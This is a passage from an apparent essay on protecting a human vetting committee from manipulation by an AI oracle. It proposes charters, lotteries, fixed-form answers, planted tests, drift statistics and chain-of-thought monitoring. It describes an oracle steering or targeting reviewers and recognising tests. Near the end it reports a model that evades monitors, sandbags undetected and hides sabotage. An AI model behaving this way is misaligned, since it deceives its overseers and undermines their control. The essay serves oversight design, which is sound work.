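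Trust can also make the oracle's record look better than it is. Suppose the oracle gives 160 answers a year and 5 per cent of them, or eight, are wrong. If the reviewers check half of all answers thoroughly, they will find about four errors. If growing trust leads them to check only one answer in ten, they will usually find one or none. An annual report listing the errors found would then show a great improvement, although the oracle was no more accurate. The reviewers could avoid this mistake by dividing the number of errors found by the number of answers checked, but with only sixteen checks a year the estimated error rate would be very uncertain.

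A committee short of time might go further and ask the oracle to assess its own record. The AI developer Anthropic has already done something similar. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models lead under human supervision. The figure had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. The ratings may be accurate, and the example isn't evidence that the models influenced anyone. But if the models shared a tendency to overstate their own contribution, the index would overstate it too.

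Outsiders might struggle to check such a summary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Similarly, only people with access to the committee's records could tell whether the oracle had described them fairly. Even an honest oracle could miss its own mistakes, since whatever misunderstanding led to a wrong answer would probably affect its summary of that answer too.

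## Designing a committee that the oracle cannot easily reshape

Capture does the most lasting damage when it reaches the committee's rules. Reviewers who come to trust the oracle might shorten their own procedure and choose like-minded successors, and both changes would remain even if that trust proved misplaced. Whoever sets up the committee should therefore protect its rules before the oracle answers any questions, because the answers may influence anyone who drafts the rules later. Most of the measures in this section rest on reasoning about the loop. Experience with human auditors supports a few, but nobody seems to have tried any of them on an oracle.

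### A charter the committee cannot amend

The first step is to write a charter that fixes how the committee works. For the committee of nine, it might include these clauses:

1. Reviewers vote on all of a quarter's questions before anyone hears an answer, and a question needs six votes.
2. Reviewers refuse any question on a written list of forbidden subjects, whatever its benefits.
3. At least ten of the forty questions each quarter concern the oracle's own reliability.
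4. An outside body appoints and pays the reviewers.
5. Only the outside body can amend the charter, and an amendment takes effect after a year.

The quota of reliability questions protects the committee's priorities. In the earlier example, the committee went from asking twenty of these questions a quarter to asking four because the answers were inconclusive, although no one voted for the change. The quota would keep the number from falling below ten, but reviewers would have to use some of their places on questions they expected to learn little from.

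The list of forbidden subjects limits the effect of misplaced trust. If the rule is to reject questions that are "too dangerous", a reviewer will reject fewer as she comes to trust the oracle more. A ban on questions about making a pathogen more infectious leaves less to her judgment. But specific wording is cruder. This ban would allow the earlier question about protecting wheat, even though the answer might help someone breed a more damaging fungus.

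Barring the committee from amending its own charter is most valuable when the oracle's influence over its members is temporary. Six reviewers who became too trusting for one quarter could approve forty bad questions. If they could also amend the charter, they could make approval easier under every later committee.

A rigid charter makes mistakes hard to correct. The people who draft it will know less about the oracle than anyone will after its first year, and a mistaken clause would apply to at least 160 questions before an amendment could correct it. The outside body could be allowed to tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only after a year. But an oracle may also benefit when the committee refuses a question, so emergency restrictions should lapse after three months unless the body renews them.

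The oracle's answers can also influence the outside body. If its members are chosen by a ministry that got three new drugs from the oracle, they may share the ministry's impatience with sceptical reviewers. It would be safer to choose people whose budgets and careers don't depend on the oracle's success, and to forbid them to consult the oracle about amendments to the committee's rules or candidates for its seats. Even then, the oracle's answers can still influence those rules and seats, though less directly.

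### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

The same outside body should control appointments and pay, because whoever controls a reviewer's income can influence her votes without replacing her. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting kinds of plant had to submit a yearly environmental audit.

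Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could disqualify anyone who filed false readings. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

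The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant by lot.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
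- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from finding more honest auditors.

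The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Checks alone would be a weak incentive if a lenient auditor could still expect plants to rehire her.

The laboratory that runs the oracle and the ministries that profit from its answers are in the same position as the plants, so none of them should choose a reviewer, set her fee or decide whether she serves again. The fee must also cover careful work, or reviewers will have good reason to skim. A second panel could vote afresh on eight of the forty questions, chosen at random, to serve the same purpose as the repeated readings.

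A second panel's vote would be a weaker check than the colleges' second measurement of a chimney, because two panels may disagree about a question without either being clearly wrong. Bonuses for matching the second panel might therefore teach reviewers to vote conventionally. The reform also addressed a financial motive. A similar reform could protect the committee's membership from people who want lenient reviewers, but it would not stop the oracle's answers from persuading an honest reviewer.

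### The pledges and accord of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving such access. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company, and METR will publish its results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's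 approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, each for a limited investigation. One of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

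The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

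Judging by the Gujarat experiment, the weak point in these arrangements is who chooses the evaluator. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A ban on equity removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on embedded evaluators, which could let someone other than the company choose them. These arrangements mainly protect evaluators from the company, but an evaluator who reads a model's output every day is about as exposed to the model's influence as a reviewer who reads every answer.

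### Vetting questions without reading answers

The safest arrangement is to have one group vet the questions and another read the answers. If a ministry asked about wheat, it would receive the answer, but the reviewers who approved the question would not. The oracle would then lose its most direct way to win the reviewers' trust, and it would find it much harder to target one of them with a well-chosen phrase.

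The oracle would still have some influence on the committee, because reviewers would hear about results such as better wheat harvests, and the people who read its answers might have a say in who joins.

Keeping the answers from reviewers makes them harder to influence, but it has a serious drawback, because they cannot learn which questions proved harmful. Suppose four of the forty questions each quarter belong to a type that looks harmless but leads to misuse half the time. Reviewers who saw the results would approve four such questions in the first quarter, learn of two misuses and refuse the type from then on. Without the results, they would approve sixteen over the year, leading to eight misuses.

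Reading the answers carries a risk too. Suppose it raises each reviewer's chance of approving a borderline question from 0.5 to 0.55. If all the questions were borderline, about 17 more would pass in a year, and if one in ten of those led to misuse, there would be about two extra misuses. That is fewer than the six that would result from reviewers not reading the answers, so in this example they should read them.

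The comparison could easily reverse if the oracle has aims of its own. The oracle would then try to win approval for the borderline questions that served those aims, so the extra approvals would not be a random sample. One such approval might do more harm than all the misuses in the example. The choice depends on whether the greater danger is an unforeseen type of harmful question or an oracle that steers its reviewers, and the committee's designers will probably not know which it is.

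They can avoid part of the dilemma, because reviewers need to know what happened after an answer, not what the answer was. Someone outside the committee could write a short summary of each case two quarters later, using headings fixed in the charter. For one of the earlier questions about crop diseases, it might read:

> The committee approved the question by seven votes to two. An employee copied the answer outside the programme, and nobody noticed for three weeks. The employee later deleted the copy, but nobody has checked who read it. There has been no known misuse and no resistant crop so far.

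The delay allows time for harm to appear and for enthusiasm to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months. But the reviewers would vote on another eighty questions before learning from the first forty. In the example, they would approve the harmful type for three quarters instead of one, leading to six misuses in the first year, only two fewer than if they learned nothing. In each later year, they would avoid all eight. Telling the reviewers about serious misuse immediately would help, provided someone other than the oracle's enthusiasts decided what was serious.

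The summary writer could become the oracle's best target, since the reviewers learn about past questions only through her. To reduce this risk, she could work from records of what people did with each answer and never read the answers. Two writers could also summarize each case separately. The writers should not use a chatbot, because chatbot summaries can introduce a slant, as they did in the experiment with product reviews.

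Even an honest summary writer can report only what people have discovered. Misuse may stay hidden for years after a benefit such as a new crop is obvious, so the summaries would tend to make past questions look safer than they were. Delayed summaries still seem better than telling the committee nothing or showing it everything. The committee could also compare its verdicts with those of a few held-out reviewers, who judge the same questions but never see the oracle's answers.

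### Panels drawn by lot

If the same nine people vote on every question, the oracle can learn over time which of them are receptive and whose vote is usually decisive. A lottery makes this knowledge less useful. The outside body could appoint a pool of 27 reviewers and draw a panel of nine each quarter, after the list of questions has closed.

Suppose two of the 27 are receptive. A randomly drawn panel of nine includes both with probability 9/27 × 8/26, or about 10 per cent. It includes neither with probability 18/27 × 17/26, or about 44 per cent, so it includes at least one about 56 per cent of the time.

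The table combines these odds with the earlier figures for a borderline question. It assumes that the oracle has made the receptive reviewers certain to approve and that each of the others approves with probability 0.5.

| Receptive reviewers on the panel | How often this happens | Chance that the question passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 25% |
| One | 46% | 36% |
| Two | 10% | 50% |

With panels drawn by lottery, the question passes 33 per cent of the time on average. A permanent committee would pass half of such questions if it happened to include both receptive reviewers and a quarter if it included neither, so the lottery can do better or worse than a permanent committee. It spreads the receptive reviewers' influence across panels but doesn't remove it. Over four quarterly draws, there is a 35 per cent chance that both sit on the same panel at least once.

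The lottery helps mainly because the oracle cannot tell which reviewers to influence. To have an average of two allies per panel, it would need six in the pool, and it would not know in advance when they would sit together. But the lottery will not help if an answer makes all 27 reviewers more trusting, because every panel will then be more trusting too.

Finding 27 qualified people may be difficult, especially in a narrow field. Each would sit for only one quarter in three on average, so they would gain experience slowly, and some panels would lack an important specialist. If the pool contains nine people each from universities, industry and the regulator, the outside body can draw three from each group. This keeps the panel balanced and hardly changes the odds that both receptive reviewers sit together, which are 8 per cent if they belong to the same group and 11 per cent if they do not.

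A lottery also makes it worthwhile to reword and resubmit a refused question, because the new panel may not share the old one's objections. The charter should therefore send reworded questions back to the reviewers who refused the original. The draw should use dice or numbered balls in front of witnesses, since software that the oracle helped to write could favour certain names.

### Fixed terms that end at different times

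The lottery draws from a pool of reviewers, and the oracle's successes may gradually change who is in it. Suppose each of the 27 reviewers serves one three-year term without reappointment, and nine leave each year. Officials could not use the oracle's success in a given year as grounds to remove a sceptic, and she would have no reason to please them in the hope of a second term.

Staggered terms also slow any change in membership. Suppose the appointing body becomes enthusiastic about the oracle and chooses only people who will approve every question. After one year the pool would contain nine such people, and fewer than 2 per cent of panels would include the six needed to approve a question without anyone else's vote. After two years the pool would contain eighteen, and 67 per cent of panels would include at least six. Staggering therefore gives others between one and two years to notice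 the change, but it cannot stop a determined appointing body.

Fixed terms also have drawbacks. They can keep a careless reviewer on the committee for three years and force a good one to leave just as she has become experienced. A reviewer with a one-in-three chance of sitting each quarter would vote on about 160 questions in her term. Longer terms would give her more experience, but also more time to become attached to an oracle that had served her well.

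Gujarat had a limit of this kind, which barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false readings were still common. The plant chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still brought in work. The experiment did not vary this limit, and reporting might have been even worse without it. The new system went further and assigned auditors by lot at the start of each year, but Duflo and colleagues could not separate its effect from those of pay and checks.

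Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reformed corporate auditing after a series of scandals, did not include the requirement. One argument for changing auditors is psychological. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, replacing reviewers might help even when nobody is paying them to be lenient, a situation closer to the oracle's case.

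Who chooses new committee members probably matters more than how often members are replaced, as Coles and colleagues' study of company boards suggests. If the appointing body favoured the oracle, frequent rotation would let that body fill more seats.

### What the oracle knows about its reviewers

To target a receptive reviewer, the oracle needs information about her, though a few lines of background text were enough in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The operators should therefore keep reviewers' names, votes and reasons out of everything the oracle receives, including its training data.

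Of the clues to a reviewer's identity, her name is the easiest to remove. A reviewer who drafts or amends a question may also reveal herself through its wording, so a clerk could rewrite every question in a standard style. The rewriting may introduce mistakes, and a superintelligent oracle might still recognise authors from clues that no clerk would notice. The oracle can also infer that at least six reviewers approved each question it receives, and 160 questions a year give it a fair picture of what the committee accepts.

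Publishing the committee's records creates a bigger difficulty. If developers train the next oracle on recent public text that includes the committee's minutes, it may know every reviewer's reasoning. But if the committee publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell who approved a harmful question or whether a human faction controls the votes. As a compromise, the committee could publish each reviewer's votes and reasons when that reviewer's term ends, and developers could agree to leave them out of training data. This works only if the developers keep that agreement and can find the copies and news reports that repeat the material.

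Reviewers could also keep their votes secret from one another until everyone has voted. This would prevent the oracle from winning over one respected reviewer and relying on her announced vote to persuade the others. However, the others would also lose a useful signal when a respected colleague had good reasons for her view.

### Short answers in a fixed form

An oracle that knows nothing about its readers can still frame an answer to influence them. A fixed form would leave it less room. For the question about wheat, each candidate gene could have its own form with three fields:

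| Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Would this change protect wheat? | Yes, no or undetermined |
| Probability | 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten |
| Main kind of evidence | One of eight listed kinds |

The form allows 3 × 11 × 8 = 264 answers, so each carries at most about 8 bits. Forty answers carry about as much information as forty typed characters, while a single 300-word reply has around 1,800 characters. The restriction mainly protects the readers' trust, and it makes targeting harder because the oracle cannot choose its own words or examples. Brevity alone does not guarantee protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI still matched the coached debaters when its messages were short and slow.

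The drawback is that the oracle can no longer contribute ideas. It could assess a gene that a scientist had thought of, but it could not suggest one. It also could not explain its verdict, so readers would have less to check. Letting the oracle attach a proof or calculations for a separate program to check would avoid some of that loss. The program would report whether the attachment was correct, and no person would see the oracle's wording.

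A determined proposer could reconstruct a long answer from many short ones. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one plan out of 1,024. Reviewers should vote on linked questions together and add up the information in all the answers. A form can also mislead readers by leaving something out. The wheat form has no field for side effects, so even an honest oracle could not warn readers about them. The people who design the forms should be as free of the oracle's influence as those who write the charter.

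### Questions about the committee itself

Some questions, such as the earlier one about relaxing a vetting rule, are unsuitable however short the answer, because the forecast could decide the outcome. The charter should therefore forbid questions about the committee's rules, members, candidates, budget and likely votes, which give the oracle its most direct way to influence the committee's membership and priorities. The ban should also cover questions about the people who appoint the reviewers, since a forecast about them could affect the membership just as easily.

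The committee would lose some good advice as a result. An oracle might be able to tell from the record that reviewers approve more dangerous questions late in long meetings, but nobody could ask it. A human consultant could look for such patterns, although she might miss some that the oracle would find.

Indirect questions are harder to exclude. Suppose a ministry asks how many new drugs will reach patients by 2035. The number depends partly on which research questions the committee approves, so a high forecast might encourage it to approve more of those questions. One test is whether the correct answer would change if the committee voted differently. A strict version would rule out almost every long-term forecast in a field where the oracle is useful. A looser version would exclude a question only if the committee's votes are one of the main causes of the outcome.

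Reviewers would then have to estimate their own importance, and those who had come to trust the oracle might be generous. The charter could send doubtful cases to the outside body, but a body that meets twice a year could not settle many of them before the quarterly vote. Until that body ruled, the committee would have to treat each doubtful question as refused.

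## Detecting influence and acting on an alarm

Lotteries, fixed terms and short answers can reduce the oracle's influence on the committee, but they don't measure how much remains. That requires testing the reviewers' judgment before the oracle answers its first question and continuing to test it afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this for an oracle, but forensic laboratories and airports have spent years secretly testing people whose job is to notice rare problems, and a committee can borrow much of its procedure from them.

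The outside body that appoints the reviewers could employ a few monitors to do this work. The monitors should report to that body and not to the committee, since they may have to say that the committee has a problem.

### Measuring judgment before the first answer

Once reviewers have read an answer, nobody can recover the judgments they would have made without it. The monitors could therefore give each of the nine reviewers the same sixty questions in the month before the oracle starts work. Each reviewer works alone, votes on every question and rates its safety from 0 to 100. The ratings can reveal changes that the votes don't. If a reviewer's rating for a type of question rises from 20 to 45, she has changed her mind considerably, even if she would refuse the question both times.

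The monitors can also record how long each reviewer takes and how often she asks for more information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI systems gradually wears down the skills that supervision requires. They suggest several warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, people stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise, or they disagree with the AI less and less often. Their position paper does not test how well these signs work together.

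Mitchell and her co-authors also recommend that people write down their own view before they see the AI's. When one of the oracle's answers bears on a question still awaiting a vote, each reviewer could rate the question, read the answer and rate the question again. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the answer changed her opinion, but not whether its facts or its framing changed it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for grading chatbot conversations. A person and an automated judge grade each conversation separately, and people see the judge's reasoning only if the case goes to a second review.

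These records have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that they amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could use them to rate staff. People also adapt to whatever others measure, so a reviewer who knows that the monitors time her can leave the file open without reading it.

### Planted questions

After the oracle starts work, the monitors plant test questions, with verdicts agreed in advance, among the real ones. Some should fail, such as a disguised request for a way to make a crop fungus more damaging. Others should pass, so that the monitors can also notice if the committee begins to refuse too much.

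The tests should be secret, because people take more care when they know someone is testing them. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001, *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*) sent samples from the same batches to up to 42 laboratories, both openly as tests and disguised as routine patient specimens. The results were unacceptable for 4.5 per cent of the open samples and 17.7 per cent of the disguised ones. Most of the differences were too small to matter to a patient, but a committee that took only announced tests could still look much better than it was.

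The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mostly serves the city's police, has tested its analysts secretly since 2015. Its quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, invents cases with known answers and submits them as if they came from police officers. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts had completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, or because several kits had consecutive case numbers. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

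Houston's analysts get a gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar if they mistake a real case for one. They also have to explain what gave the test away, which helps the quality division make the next one more realistic. A vetting committee should copy this reward, because a reviewer who recognises a test and doesn't report it makes the committee's results look better than they are.

A committee faces some difficulties that a laboratory does not. A planted question that it wrongly approves must not reach the oracle, so a clerk has to intercept it after the vote. If the reviewers normally read the answers, they will soon notice that some approved questions never receive one. Planted questions also need a clear verdict. The monitors might ask three outside specialists to judge each question separately and keep only the ones on which all three agree, but this would exclude borderline questions,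 where a small amount of influence matters most.

Airports plant tests on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of the real objects that testers tried to smuggle through, so the tests seem to measure the right skill. But the screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled objects (79 per cent) than of the projected threats.

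The projected threats may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, a threat may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb may seem to float. A planted question might likewise stand out because it comes from an institute nobody has heard of. The monitors should therefore use the committee's score to track changes over time, not to estimate how many dangerous questions get through.

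Even changes in scores over time can mislead. The airport screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images once the average score approaches 90 per cent. A committee's monitors should likewise retire planted questions that nearly everyone gets right.

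The monitors also have to decide beforehand how to count abstentions. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 secret test cases in which Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they called 40.3 per cent of the comparisons inconclusive even though a correct answer existed. The laboratory doesn't count these as errors, because some of the evidence was too poor to support a conclusion. If it did, its error rate would rise from zero to about 40 per cent. On the committee of nine, where approval takes six votes, a reviewer who switches from approving to abstaining helps block a question without casting a wrong vote. It would be safest to report the results both with and without abstentions.

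### How many planted questions it takes

A committee sees too few planted questions to reveal a moderate change quickly. Suppose it wrongly approves 10 per cent of those it should refuse, and the monitors want to know whether this share has risen to p. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, the number they need in each period is approximately

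n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + p(1 − p)] / (p − 0.1)².

| Wrongful approvals rise from 10% to | Planted questions needed before and again after |
|---|---|
| 15% | 683 |
| 20% | 196 |
| 30% | 59 |
| 40% | 29 |

Houston aims for secret tests to make up about 5 per cent of its casework. If a committee vetted forty questions a quarter, two would be planted at that rate, and collecting 196 would take more than 24 years. At ten a quarter, it would still take nearly five years. Even if all forty questions were tests, the committee would need almost five quarters to detect that its wrongful approvals had doubled.

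Nine reviewers vote on each planted question, but their votes are not independent, because several reviewers can misjudge the same question when its danger is well hidden. A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviewers and ρ measures how closely their votes on the same question agree, from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.3, nine votes count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6 independent ones. The monitors could then detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in individual reviewers' wrongful votes with about 74 planted questions in each period.

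Votes by the same reviewer are not independent either, since a lenient person tends to be lenient on every question. This matters less if the monitors compare each reviewer's votes with her own earlier record, because her usual level of leniency cancels out.

Repeating questions also keeps their difficulty the same across tests. Suppose that between the baseline and a later test, 12 per cent of a reviewer's verdicts change from right to wrong and 2 per cent change from wrong to right. Her wrongful approvals again rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but the monitors could detect this with about 108 repeated questions, compared with 392 different ones. But she may remember a question and repeat her old verdict, which would hide the change. Rewording the question would help, but could also change how dangerous it looks.

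Scoring an individual reviewer also takes time. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. A screener needed an average of 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats, before a score has consequences for anyone. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If r is the original reliability, a test k times as long has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

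If planted questions worked like the airport's images, a score based on ten of them would have a reliability of only about 0.16. A reviewer who judged ten a quarter would see 120 in a three-year term, too few for her score to be reliable enough even for a first indication. Three wrong answers in one quarter would therefore not be a good reason to remove her.

### A chart for each reviewer

The committee's average can hide a large change in one reviewer's ratings. If the oracle wins over one receptive reviewer and her safety ratings rise by 45 points while her eight colleagues' ratings stay the same, the average rises by only 5 points. It would rise by the same amount if all nine reviewers' ratings rose by 5 points. The monitors therefore need a chart for each reviewer as well as one for the whole committee.

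Each point on a reviewer's chart could show how far her average rating for the quarter's ten planted questions differs from her baseline for similar questions. If her individual ratings typically vary by 15 points, the average of ten will vary by about 15/√10, or 4.7 points, by chance. A 45-point jump would be unmistakable, but a 5-point jump would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

With nine reviewers and four quarters, the monitors make 36 checks a year. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there would be an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when no reviewer had changed. Raising the limit to three times the usual variation, or about 14 points, would reduce that to about 9 per cent. But a reviewer could then stay 8 points above her baseline for years without setting off an alarm.

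A running total can reveal such a small but lasting change. Suppose a reviewer's ratings exceed her baseline by 8, 7, 9 and 6 points in successive quarters. None of these crosses the 14-point limit, but their total of 30 exceeds the equivalent four-quarter limit of about 28. This calculation assumes that the baseline is exact. An error in the baseline would shift every later difference in the same direction, so it is worth using many questions to measure the baseline at the start.

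The limits should also allow for quarters with unusually hard questions. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly comparison between an automated judge and human raters on about 300 examples. The developers allow the judge a wider range when the human raters disagree more with one another. A committee's monitors could likewise widen the limits when people outside the committee disagree about the quarter's questions.

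### Separating influence from learning

A chart can show that a reviewer has changed, but not why. Reviewers can drift even if nobody is trying to influence them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to act as members of a research ethics board and judge 240 proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start, while participants who saw a constant mix did not change. In related experiments, people judging whether dots were blue shifted in the same way, even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent.

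Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that such shifts sometimes make perfect sense. They usually would not for a vetting committee, because a question doesn't become more dangerous when the others that month are safe. If proposers learned which questions the committee refuses and stopped submitting them, the reviewers might become stricter about harmless ones. Planted questions also change the mix, so the monitors should keep the proportion of planted questions constant.

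Tiredness can cause drift too. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, cites a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more projected threats after only ten minutes. If the monitors always put the planted questions at the end of a long meeting, they might mistake the committee's fatigue for the oracle's influence.

Held-out reviewers, who never see the oracle's answers, can help distinguish its influence from other causes of drift, such as fatigue or a changing mix of questions. They need to review the questions in the same order and at the same pace as the committee. If one of those other causes made the committee's decisions drift, the reviewers' decisions should drift too.

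Honest learning is harder to separate, so the monitors could use two held-out groups. One would learn nothing about earlier answers, while the other would read neutral summaries of what happened after each one. Here is an invented example for one type of question:

| Group | Average safety rating at the baseline | Average a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| Held-out reviewers who read summaries | 40 | 58 | +18 |
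| Held-out reviewers who read nothing | 40 | 43 | +3 |

General causes would explain 3 points of the committee's change, and the facts in the summaries another 15. The remaining 7 points come closest to capture, because people who read the even-handed summaries changed less. But useful facts that were in the answers and not in the summaries may also explain those points. And if each group has nine people whose changes typically vary by 10 points, a 7-point gap could easily be chance.

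The oracle's influence may also reach held-out reviewers through colleagues or the press. If newspapers praised its discoveries and this raised the uninformed group's ratings by 6 points, the monitors would attribute those points to a general cause and subtract them, even though the oracle had produced them. Recruiting reviewers who work elsewhere and asking them at each session what they have heard would reduce this problem, but would not solve it if the oracle became famous. Two groups of nine would also require eighteen more qualified people, who would all read the dangerous questions.

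### Appointments and rule changes

Ratings reveal little about changes in the committee's membership or rules, so the monitors should log every proposal to appoint someone or change a rule. Each entry should include the date, who made the proposal, which of the oracle's answers that person had read, and who would benefit.

Suppose striking answers about drug design arrive in ten of the year's 52 weeks, and people make six proposals to loosen the vetting rules that year. If the proposals' timing were unrelated to the answers, about one would fall in those ten weeks. Three would not be remarkable, since three or more would fall there by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Five or more would do so by chance only about once in 750 years.

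Even five such proposals would not prove capture, because a good answer is a sensible reason to reconsider a rule. The log's main use is to show the monitors which proposals to examine. They could then ask whether each proposal relies on a fact in the answer or on the impression the answer made, and whether held-out reviewers who read a neutral account would support it.

### Giving the oracle different readers

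The monitors can also test the oracle directly by putting an identical question to it on behalf of different readers:

1. They choose a harmless question that the committee has already approved.
2. They give it to newly reset copies of the oracle, each with a line describing an invented reader. One reader might be enthusiastic about AI and impatient with rules, and another might be a sceptical statistician.
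3. They repeat each version many times, because an oracle may word its answer differently even for the same reader.
4. People outside the committee compare the answers without knowing which reader each one was for.

If the comparers guessed which of two readers each of sixty answers was written for, they would get about thirty right by luck. They would get forty or more right by luck less than 1 per cent of the time, so a score that high would mean the oracle was probably adapting its answers to the reader.

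An oracle can adapt an answer to its reader without manipulating them, for example by explaining a chemical term to a lawyer. The comparers should look for differences between the answers in the facts that bear on approval. In the earlier crop disease example, it would be alarming if only the sceptic's answer mentioned the three-week lapse.

This test is useful even if the operators try to hide the reviewers' identities, because they may not fully succeed. It must include cues that could trigger targeting, since standard tests missed the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Jiang and colleagues' one-sentence changes to customers' messages are a good model for such cues.

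The test's main weakness is that the oracle may recognise it. The oracle could spot the description of an invented reader as easily as Houston's analysts spotted neat handwriting, and then give everyone the same balanced answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents might learn what their supervisors are unlikely to inspect and keep problems there. A difference between the answers is therefore good evidence of targeting, but identical answers are only weak evidence that the oracle is safe.

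### Reading the oracle's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the oracle did this, the monitors could look for passages about the readers instead of the question. For example, a plan to mention the successful crops first because one reviewer is impatient would be much clearer evidence of an attempt to influence the committee than anything in the answer.

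This method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document calling the drop in monitorability "substantial". The news site Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

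Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions and showed no sign of hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Fortune (2026) reported that several experts were more worried about later models. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the looped Transformer technique used in Astra until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

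To calculate what a committee would lose, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the oracle is trying to manipulate its readers, and that an honest oracle's reasoning looks suspicious 1 per cent of the time.

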